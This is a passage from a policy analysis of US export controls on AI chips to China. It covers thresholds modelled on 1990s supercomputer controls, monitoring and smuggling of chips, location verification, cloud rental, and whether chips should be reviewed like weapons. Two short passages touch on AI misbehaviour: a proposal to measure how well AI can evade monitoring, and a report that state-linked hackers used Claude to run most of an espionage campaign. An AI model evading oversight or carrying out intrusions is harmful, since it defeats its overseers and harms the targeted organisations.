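| Lower TPP, higher density | 1,600 and 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 gigabytes per second | About 4,000 | Yes |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or just over 1 percent, below the second test's threshold of 2,400, making it almost the strongest chip of its size that the processing tests allow. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need a performance density below 1.6 to stay outside the test, so it would have to spread its performance over at least 1,500 square millimeters. The three tests match the limits BIS had in force when Nvidia designed the H20, so the close fit is unsurprising.

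Nvidia cut the H20's processing power but kept the fast memory. The chip has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it moves data to and from memory faster. This makes it poorly suited to training large models but good for answering users' questions, which often depends more on memory. The Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it would ban sales of the H20 to China, then reversed itself a few months later.

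To escape every test in the bill, Nvidia would have to cut the H20's memory bandwidth by about two thirds. It would also have to slow the connections between chips, because the bill caps the two speeds combined at 1,700 gigabytes per second.

A company could also design chips to fit these limits. To discourage this, later versions of the bill ban chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. But a new chip with the H20's processing and fast memory would fall below the ban's threshold, so it would go to Congress for review instead. A cutoff date is harder to design around than a performance threshold, but it also covers new products that pose no greater risk than old ones.

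### The computer controls of the 1990s

Congress has written a computing threshold into export law before. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers based on their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1992, a computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The Commerce Department raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

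In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and other buyers needed one above 7,000. The gap between the two thresholds caused problems. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Chinese army weapons institute got a Sun Microsystems computer from a Hong Kong distributor, and China returned it after the sale came to light.

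Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in a tier-3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments then had 10 days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license.

Congress reviewed changes to the threshold. The president could raise it only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. The justification had to cover whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, all the military uses of the computers he wanted to free from control, and the effect of those uses on American security. The law did not give Congress a special vote on the change.

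On July 26, 1999, President Clinton told Congress that he would raise the notice threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The change took effect on February 1, 2000, and on the same day he announced another increase, to 12,500. The separate threshold above which civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a license rose faster.

| Announced | License line for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
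| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Five increases in two and a half years raised the threshold 27-fold, to nearly a thousand times its 1992 level of 195 MTOPS. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in October 2000, and President Bush's January 2002 increase took effect in just over two months.

Some increase in the notice line was unavoidable. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 1998 line. If the line had never moved, exporters would have had to notify the government when they sold ordinary office computers to China. But a computer can be common and still have military uses. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, less than half the 1998 line.

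#### What auditors found

GAO repeatedly found the reasons for the increases inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the 1996 relaxation, which relied on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that the government could no longer control such computers, but it lacked evidence and did not examine how countries of concern might use them. GAO's *Export Controls* (February 2000) added that the executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests its thresholds protected.

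The 2002 increase is the clearest case of a threshold set to suit a product. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for the change. The new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS was just high enough to cover a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, and the president's report to Congress predicted that such servers would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the 10 manufacturers named in the report and found that only Unisys was making the server in May (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce officials told GAO that they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

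The report also said these computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. The State Department answered that controls no longer worked because buyers could link smaller machines into clusters. GAO pointed to an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The departments had not settled this technical question, on which the decision depended, and the president's report to Congress did not mention the disagreement.

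GAO published this review on August 2, 2002, five months after the new threshold took effect. By then, exporters could ship the machines without a license.

#### A new measure in 2006

MTOPS was also a poor measure. It took little account of how fast a computer retrieved data or how well its processors were connected, and it did not work well for clusters. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, all recommended abandoning it. CSIS also argued that no single measure would be adequate. Clinton had wanted to end the controls, but the law required them, and the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003.

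Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, since everyone in the system understood it. The government eventually replaced it with a measure that counted a computer's arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave extra weight to vector processors, which perform one operation on many numbers at once. In February 2006 President Bush set the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second.

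GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the new report had the same weaknesses as before. Officials could not document why they had chosen a threshold of 0.75 over other levels. Since the 2002 increase, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern, with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would no longer need a license.

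The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to list every military use of computers when technology changed so quickly, and that many of the 29 machines were becoming obsolete. This was a reasonable complaint about the law, but GAO noted that a computer obsolete for the American government may still help another country's armed forces, and that the agencies had neither told Congress the requirement was impractical nor asked to change it.

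The improved threshold for supercomputers did not suit AI chips. It counted 64-bit arithmetic, but developers train AI models mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. BIS had to devise a new measure, TPP, for these chips. A law that fixed the unit of measurement as well as the threshold would have blocked that change.

### Ways to update the line

#### A number fixed in law

If Congress writes the number into law and lets nobody change it, no company can persuade an agency to raise it. The Itanium episode is a good reason to want that protection. The drawback is that a fixed number becomes outdated, as the AECA's dollar thresholds have because of inflation since 1981. A compute threshold could become outdated much faster, since the 36-fold drift in the earlier table takes only two years.

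An expiry date would limit the damage from an outdated threshold. The ban reported for the defense bill lasts at least 18 months, so Congress would soon have to revisit the ban to extend it. Short deadlines work only if Congress can pass a new law in time. Otherwise the limit lapses, which is what its opponents would want.

#### An index

Congress could instead write a formula and require BIS to use it to adjust the threshold each year, as many laws do for inflation. Choosing what the threshold should follow would be difficult, because the two obvious choices would move it in opposite directions.

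Suppose Congress wanted review whenever a buyer could train a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations. It would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the threshold would fall from 37,000 H100-equivalents to about 1,000 in two years, and Congress would soon be reviewing some of the small orders that universities and hospitals place. An error in the estimated rate of progress would also compound. If the true gain were threefold a year, the right threshold after two years would be about 4,100, four times as high.

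If Congress cared about the American lead, it could set the threshold as a share of the computing power installed in the United States. With American capacity growing by half each year, a threshold of 37,000 would rise to about 83,000 in two years. The number of notices would stay manageable, but buyers could do more and more without review. Updating the threshold this way would also require figures on American companies' chips, which the companies do not publish in full.

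Indexing the threshold is a better way to control the number of notices than to track how dangerous a sale is. It would work for partner countries, where the concern is very large purchases, but poorly for China, where a few hundred chips may matter.

#### Tested ability

The threshold could also depend on what models can do. A government laboratory could test new models each year for abilities that worry officials, such as breaking into computer networks, and find the smallest amount of compute that had produced each one. BIS would then set the threshold at that amount. Unlike a fixed threshold or an index, this would tie the number to the harm.

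The tests would have to cover finished models, because a threshold based on pretraining alone would miss gains from later training. Radar Digital reported that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's ability index because of the reinforcement learning that followed. Kaplan proposes that developers pace their own work by combining tests of finished models with measures of how well AI can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building new systems. Kaplan also proposes giving independent evaluators access inside the companies.

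Officials would also need to know how much compute each model took to train, and outsiders' estimates are unreliable. Nesov guessed that one generation of Claude Opus was trained on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, then cut that to perhaps 25,000 after Anthropic's disclosure. Halving a threshold because of a revised estimate like this would change which sales need review, so Congress would have to require developers to report their training compute.

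Test results can also mislead. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Test results could prompt officials to review the threshold, but they are too noisy to justify changing it automatically.

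#### An agency decision with notice to Congress

The 2026 bills come closest to the 1998 law. H.R. 6875, as introduced, would let BIS change the technical limits 18 months after the administration submits its AI strategy, if the Operating Committee approves by majority vote. That clause does not require notice to Congress. According to Khawam, the House committee's version lengthened the wait to 24 months and also required 30 days of advance consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and a finding that the change would not harm national security. Because the strategy has no deadline, the limits could stay fixed for much longer than two years.

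This arrangement lets technical staff correct a bad threshold while keeping Congress informed. The MTOPS record suggests that notifying Congress is weak protection on its own, because presidents sent thin reports and raised the threshold anyway. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress consider barring further changes until the executive branch had fully complied with the reporting law. For chips, Congress could require GAO to publish its assessment before an increase takes effect. A 60-day wait would probably be too short, since GAO finished its review of the 2006 change nearly five months after the president's report.

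The bills could also make it easier to lower a limit than to raise one. A slow process makes sense for raising a limit, since BIS cannot recall chips that have shipped. Lowering one is more urgent when a company has just designed a product to stay under it, and a mistake is easier to reverse. H.R. 6875 already partly works this way, because it covers any data-center chip that BIS classifies under control-list entries 3A090 or 4A090, as well as those above its own limits. Read literally, the bill would let BIS bring a new chip like the H20 under review by widening one of those entries, without waiting 18 months, but BIS could not release a chip above the bill's limits by narrowing an entry.

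## After delivery: monitoring, diversion and remote access

Wherever Congress set the threshold, officials would still approve each sale based on the buyer's promises to keep the goods, guard them and use them only for certain purposes. American officials check these promises more thoroughly for the most sensitive weapons than for AI chips, and even the weapons checks have gaps. A company can also rent chips in another country and get the computing it wants without importing anything.

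### Checks on weapons

A government that buys American weapons must promise not to hand them to anyone else, or use them for purposes other than those they were sold for, without the president's consent. If the Gulf government that bought $500 million of air-defense missiles wanted to pass them to a neighbor, the president would have to notify Congress before agreeing. A buyer that seriously breaks the promise can lose the right to buy more.

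Since 1996 the AECA has also required the executive branch to monitor weapons after delivery. The State Department monitors sales by companies through a program called Blue Lantern. Embassy staff make a few hundred checks a year, chosen by risk, not at random. They make some before State grants a license, to verify that the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, to verify that the goods arrived.

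Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's program for monitoring government sales, is stricter about the most sensitive weapons. A buyer of shoulder-fired Stinger missiles has to follow a security plan, and American officers count the missiles by serial number, normally once a year. Officers give most other equipment only a general look when they visit a base for another reason. GAO found in 2011 that night-vision devices could get different levels of oversight depending on whether the buyer got them through a government or commercial sale.

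Inventories of delivered weapons can fall badly behind schedule. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion, or 59 percent, of the $1.7 billion of closely monitored weapons that the United States had given Ukraine. The inspector general had not investigated whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so the figure does not show that any were lost.

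A full count would still not show how a buyer uses its equipment. In 2018 Guatemalan forces intimidated American embassy staff using Jeeps that the Defense Department had provided. GAO reported in 2022 that the department had designed its Golden Sentry program to check that equipment was secure and accounted for, not to look for misuse.

Congress also gets a new report, and sometimes another review, when officials upgrade a weapon before delivery, as with the Bahrain sale. Chip sales have no equivalent, though Nvidia's software updates often make chips it has already sold run AI models faster.

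### Checks on chips

BIS's end-use checks work much like Blue Lantern. An export control officer posted abroad, or an agent sent from the United States, visits the buyer before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. BIS completed roughly 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023 across all kinds of dual-use products. It does not do a yearly count of AI chips by serial number.

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the suspected smuggling has occurred. BIS has since lost about a fifth of its staff.

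US inspectors in China need the government's cooperation, because visits go through the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS restricts exports to a company if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and can put the company on the Entity List if the delay lasts another 60. This gives Beijing a reason to allow visits, but inspectors still can't arrive without warning.

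The January 2026 rule on H200 sales therefore relies heavily on certifications, including one on how the buyer screens its customers. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS concluded, according to Khawam, that the certifications face "significant verification challenges". Chips can move to another user once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military.

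To test Tencent's certification, for example, inspectors would have to go through the records of its cloud business and work out who was behind each account. A military laboratory could rent capacity through an ordinary software company, and the account would look like thousands of others.

Chris McGuire concluded that no policy could let China buy AI chips and still be enforceable and protect American security. Supporters of the sales can reply that officials at least know who received the chips when they are licensed, which they don't when the chips are smuggled. I think that is right, but it only supports knowing where the chips went and gives no reason to believe the certifications.

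### Smuggling cases

In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. They admitted exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, $160 million buys 4,000 to 6,400 chips, at most about a sixth of the 37,000 needed for the 10^26 training run.

Federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case in March 2026, charging a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. At $25,000 per chip, $510 million would buy at most about 20,000 chips. The men allegedly set out dummy servers to fool inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

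The case that drew attention in Congress in November is at an even earlier stage and rests on suspicion, which is weaker evidence than a charge or a guilty plea. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China get restricted chips. American authorities also suspect one of its former executives of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

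Smuggling clearly happens, though its scale is uncertain. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is nearly as many chips as BIS later approved for Tencent, but no reviewer saw an application from the real buyers of the smuggled chips.

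### Checking where a chip is

Officials could find smuggled chips more easily if each chip could prove roughly where it was. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), so

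greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for their reply, while chips in Singapore could reply in a few. Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close without stealing its key or breaking its security.

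Nvidia is starting to use a version of this. On November 30 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to track where chips are, and it covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Even if all were Blackwells, they would make up less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026).

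Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one building in Kuala Lumpur from another. A buyer can also disconnect the chips. Chips that stop responding should prompt a visit, though some customers have legitimate security reasons for keeping their servers offline.

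Nvidia can drop its requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give tracking a legal basis. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips going abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, as far as practicable.

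The department could choose the method, so it could settle for periodic inspections and never require chips to signal their location, as Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argued that inspections should be random or at very short notice, or a buyer could move things before the auditors arrived. The alleged dummy servers make this a serious objection. Rehman also objected that the committee's deadlines were longer than those in the original bill. Chips that reach G42 during the first year could arrive without any mechanism.

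In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips (*Newsroom America's Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later Nvidia decided to require customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which supports Foster's account for at least some kind of tracking.

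Congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal described the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it apparently still allows a choice of method.

### Renting what a company cannot buy

A location check would not detect a company in Beijing remotely using a chip in Malaysia around the clock. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a Chinese developer could rent 37,000 H100s for 90 days for about $160 million, which would provide enough compute for the 10^26-operation training run.

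Arms law has long covered this kind of arrangement. The AECA applies to defense services, such as training and technical help, as well as to weapons. The president must also notify Congress before leasing major weapons worth more than set amounts to a foreign government for a year or more, so the Gulf government could not avoid review by leasing its missiles instead of buying them.

BIS took a different view of computing. In advisory opinions beginning in 2009, it told companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit the equipment to its customer. The user could still break the rules by exporting controlled software or technology.

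In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a Cloud Security Act to deal with what they called a loophole. Gottheimer said adversaries should not be able to dodge controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), but a provider that profits from suspicious customers might choose not to report them.

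BIS's rule of November 19 goes further, but it still does not treat the rental itself as an export. It relies on the license requirement, described earlier, for chips going to data centers that supply more than about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster explained that the requirement also applies when a data center later changes its use, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. A Japanese company that bought chips to serve Japanese customers could therefore need a license if it later took on a large Chinese customer.

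Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The Korea Times reported that Chinese AI companies were trying in November to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared tighter rules.

The threshold is low enough to stop large training runs at a single provider, but not to stop a company from running a finished model. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 years on 760 H100s. The rule applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

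The Remote Access Security Act would address the rental by extending ECRA to foreign users' remote access to controlled items, so BIS could require a license for the access itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Lawmakers were still pressing for it in November, but it is not among the three bills that Faisal listed for the defense package. The reported version of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Until leaders release the text, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the Remote Access Security Act it replaces.

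### What a review of shipments would miss

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 37,000 H100-equivalents for one training run. The table compares five ways it could get them if both the review in the published versions of Mast's bill and the November rule applied.

| How the developer gets the compute | What BIS would see | What Congress would see |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H200s for a data center in Shanghai | License application | Buyer, quantity and BIS's analysis |
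| Buys through a front company in Malaysia | Application in the front company's name | Nothing |
| Rents from one data center in Japan | Application, if the seller knows about the customer | Nothing |
| Rents 750 from each of 50 unconnected providers in Japan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rents from a data center in Virginia | Nothing | Nothing |

Congress would examine direct sales closely but miss the other four routes. Stricter review would also make those routes more attractive, although smugglers risk prison and few developers could coordinate one training run across 50 providers.

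Congress could cover more of the items in the table by asking what happened after each approval. BIS could report every year how many approved chips each buyer had installed, where they were, and which Chinese-headquartered customers had rented large amounts of compute. Sellers and cloud companies would supply most of that information, so BIS would need enough inspectors to check a sample of it through unannounced visits.

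## Whether compute is enough like a weapon to need the same review

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues for reviewing chip sales by comparing chips with weapons. "Technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight," according to *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), which the committee issued when it approved his bill. Congress has reviewed arms sales since the 1970s, so on this view it should review chip sales too.

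The comparison could justify three quite different changes, and an argument for one of them is often a poor argument for the others.

| Change | What it would mean for AI chips | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling Congress | BIS sends the committees a notice before it issues a license | Commerce's notice for 600-series military equipment |
| Giving Congress a vote | The license waits while Congress considers a resolution against it, under rules that guarantee a vote | Section 36 of the AECA |
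| Treating chips as weapons | The State Department licenses exports, and the arms embargo covers China | Commercial satellites from 1999 |

Treating chips as weapons would be the most far-reaching option, and most of its effects would fall outside China. Exporters would need the State Department's permission, or an exemption, to ship chips to Germany or Japan. A foreign company that built an H200 into a server would need American permission to resell it, because the arms rules apply however small the share of American content. Nvidia would need authorization to share controlled design data with engineers on work visas in California. No published version of Mast's bill goes that far.

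### What armed forces do with compute

Mast's committee listed command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons as military uses of AI chips, but gave no examples. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has gone further than Mast, comparing chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Khawam reported.

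In October 2025 Reuters reported on Chinese procurement notices, patents and research papers that showed the armed forces and their suppliers trying to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in drones and battle planning. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI to drive itself on support missions. Some buyers requested Nvidia chips in their notices. Procurement notices and patents show what institutions wanted to buy or hoped to build, but they don't prove that a weapon works.

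Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That could be literally true even if military laboratories use them, since a laboratory can buy from a reseller or rent from a cloud company.

The clearest public case of AI being used for intelligence involved no chip exports. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Because the hackers used a model that an American company ran for its customers, even the strictest review of chip shipments would not have stopped them.

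Military usefulness is a good reason to control chips, as BIS already does, but a weaker reason to call them weapons. A Sidewinder missile has no civilian use, while the same H200 can pick out targets or answer customer complaints. Mast's own committee called the chips "dual-use technologies", and Congress wrote a separate law for dual-use goods because many of them matter to armies. To justify a role for Congress, Mast also needs to show that BIS can't be trusted to judge the risk alone. Tencent's license for 150,000 chips, which BIS approved after the Pentagon had listed the company, is better evidence of that than the chips' military uses.

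### Private buyers and short-lived chips

Opponents of the comparison point out that governments buy weapons, while private companies buy most AI chips, in enormous numbers and for ordinary business. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cited the International Energy Agency's estimate that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and its forecast that this would grow 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Congress could not review purchases on that scale one at a time.

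But a review would not have to cover all of that spending, which includes buildings and cooling equipment as well as chips. American companies also put much of it into data centers at home, which involves no export. BIS expected only about 100 license applications a year for China under its January rule. The AECA also already covers sales by private companies. The volume of trade is therefore a strong argument against putting chips on the weapons list or requiring a notice for every order to a partner country, but a weak argument against reviewing sales to China.

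Chips also go out of date quickly, so delay matters more for them than for a fighter that will fly for 40 years. If a chip earns money for five years, a 30-day wait uses up less than 2 percent of its working life. Nvidia said that BIS took more than half a year to review its H200 sales, or about 10 percent of that life. A company worried about delay therefore has more to gain from faster BIS reviews than from avoiding review by Congress. A buyer in Germany, however, doesn't wait for a license now and would notice a new 30-day pause.

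### What happens after a bad sale

In one respect, a sale of chips is harder to undo than a sale of weapons. A country that buys American fighters needs American spare parts, ammunition and training for decades. After the 1979 revolution the United States cut off support for Iran's F-14s, and Iran struggled to keep them flying. Nvidia's H200 chips need much less support once they are running, and would keep working if Nvidia stopped sending software updates and replacement parts.

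The buyer also keeps whatever it made with the chips. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other machines long after the original chips have worn out. If BIS revoked Tencent's license a year after delivery, it could stop further shipments but not retrieve a model Tencent had already trained.

Supporters of sales reply that a customer who wants the next generation of chips has to stay on good terms with Washington. David Sacks's argument about leverage depends on this. But the United States has leverage only if it is willing to cut the customer off, and in 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on H20 sales within months.

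How much a sale changes national power depends on its size. Chris McGuire, a former official who has criticized the approvals, calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The figure appears in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the advocacy group FDD Action. It is plausible if Chinese output roughly doubles every year. Khawam wrote that nearly 900,000 H200s would be about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, which puts their output that year at about 450,000. With annual doubling, they would make just over 3 million H200-equivalents from 2026 through 2028 combined, or 3.6 million in 2029 alone.

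Far fewer than 3 million chips have been delivered. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and although sales then rose, they remained far below what BIS had approved. Four thousand chips for BYD will not shift the balance between two countries. The danger comes from the large approvals, which are a good reason for a check before chips ship, while Congress can still affect the outcome.

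McGuire thinks the only sensible policy is to ban all AI chip exports to China, not to have Congress review the sales. A ban follows more naturally from his evidence, because a review makes sense only if some of the sales might be acceptable.

### Would Huawei fill the gap?

Sacks and Nvidia argue that refusing to sell to China helps Huawei. Jensen Huang told investors in 2025 that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He also complained that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies.

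Market share figures seem to support him. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

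But domestic share is the wrong measure, because it can rise while China's supply of new compute falls. If Chinese companies got 450,000 H200-equivalents from domestic factories and another 450,000 from Nvidia, the domestic share would be half. If the Nvidia chips were blocked and domestic output stayed the same, the share would rise to 100 percent, but China would get half as much new compute. Huawei replaces the lost chips only if it can make more than it would have made anyway.

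Production estimates suggest that Huawei can't match Nvidia's output for at least several years. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. They estimated that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict its main ways of expanding. McGuire estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's now and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

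Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that the training version of Huawei's Ascend 960 chip would arrive nine months early. Huawei admitted at the same time that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. This matters because a company that already sells everything it can make gains few extra sales when a competitor leaves.

Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period. Chinese engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's, and that software improves as more people use it. Higher prices for scarce chips also give Huawei more money to invest. But Beijing is pushing its companies toward Chinese chips whether or not Nvidia can sell there. Khawam described reports that it had required them to buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media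 in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If that is Beijing's policy, American sales would give China compute now and delay its independence only a little.

The risk of driving Chinese developers away from American products is a weak argument against notifying Congress of chip sales, because a Chinese buyer who waits another 30 days for H200s cannot get the same amount of compute from Huawei in that time. It is a stronger argument against a permanent ban, and stronger still against treating chips as weapons, because an embargo would give Chinese developers no reason to keep working with American products.

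#### How far Nvidia has moved

Nvidia's position changed in late 2026. Huang opposed Mast's bill in January. In November, during the 11 days between his resignation and reinstatement, the company announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. On November 30, after his return, it said it would support efforts by Congress to limit which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), which called the new measures a pivot.

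Huang still argued for selling chips, though. On December 1 he told House members in written remarks that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. He accepted that national security required some boundaries, but said that within them America was stronger when its companies competed. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. He was neutral on the law itself, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job was to comply.

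So Nvidia has accepted limits that Congress writes in advance. It has not endorsed a review of each sale, and fixed limits might suit it better, since a company can plan around them more easily than around a vote. It also had strong reasons to sound cooperative. Its market value had fallen by more than $2 trillion since October, and its chief executive was about to face four committees. In September, a group of trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, had still been lobbying against chip bills in the defense package. In their letter, they opposed the location-tracking bill partly on the grounds that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would do harm.

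### What happened to satellites

The closest thing to a test of treating chips as weapons came in 1999, when the United States moved commercial satellites to its weapons list. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite made by the American company Loral had crashed soon after takeoff. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, helped examine the failure. A House committee later concluded that American companies had passed on knowledge that could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral paid $20 million to settle the government's case, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

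President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from State to Commerce that same year. Congress reversed the move, and from March 1999 State's stricter rules applied to all buyers. A British or Canadian operator then needed a State Department license for its satellite.

American companies then lost market share. The figure that critics of the law quoted most often has the American share of commercial satellite sales falling from 83 percent in 1999 to about 50 percent by 2008. Another has the American share of satellite exports falling from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. These figures measure different things and circulated mainly among people campaigning for repeal, but both show a decline.

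It is much less clear how much of the loss the law caused. The second figure starts four years before the law took effect, so it includes any decline that was already under way. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut demand for satellites, and a weak euro made European ones cheaper. Operators also ordered only perhaps 20 to 25 large communications satellites a year, so each contract was worth four or five percentage points of market share, and a couple of unlucky years could look like a collapse.

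Sales to China are direct evidence for part of the effect. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites without American-controlled parts, and Chinese operators bought several and launched them on Chinese rockets. American companies could not compete for those orders. European buyers could also choose these satellites to avoid State Department paperwork, but it is harder to say how many did.

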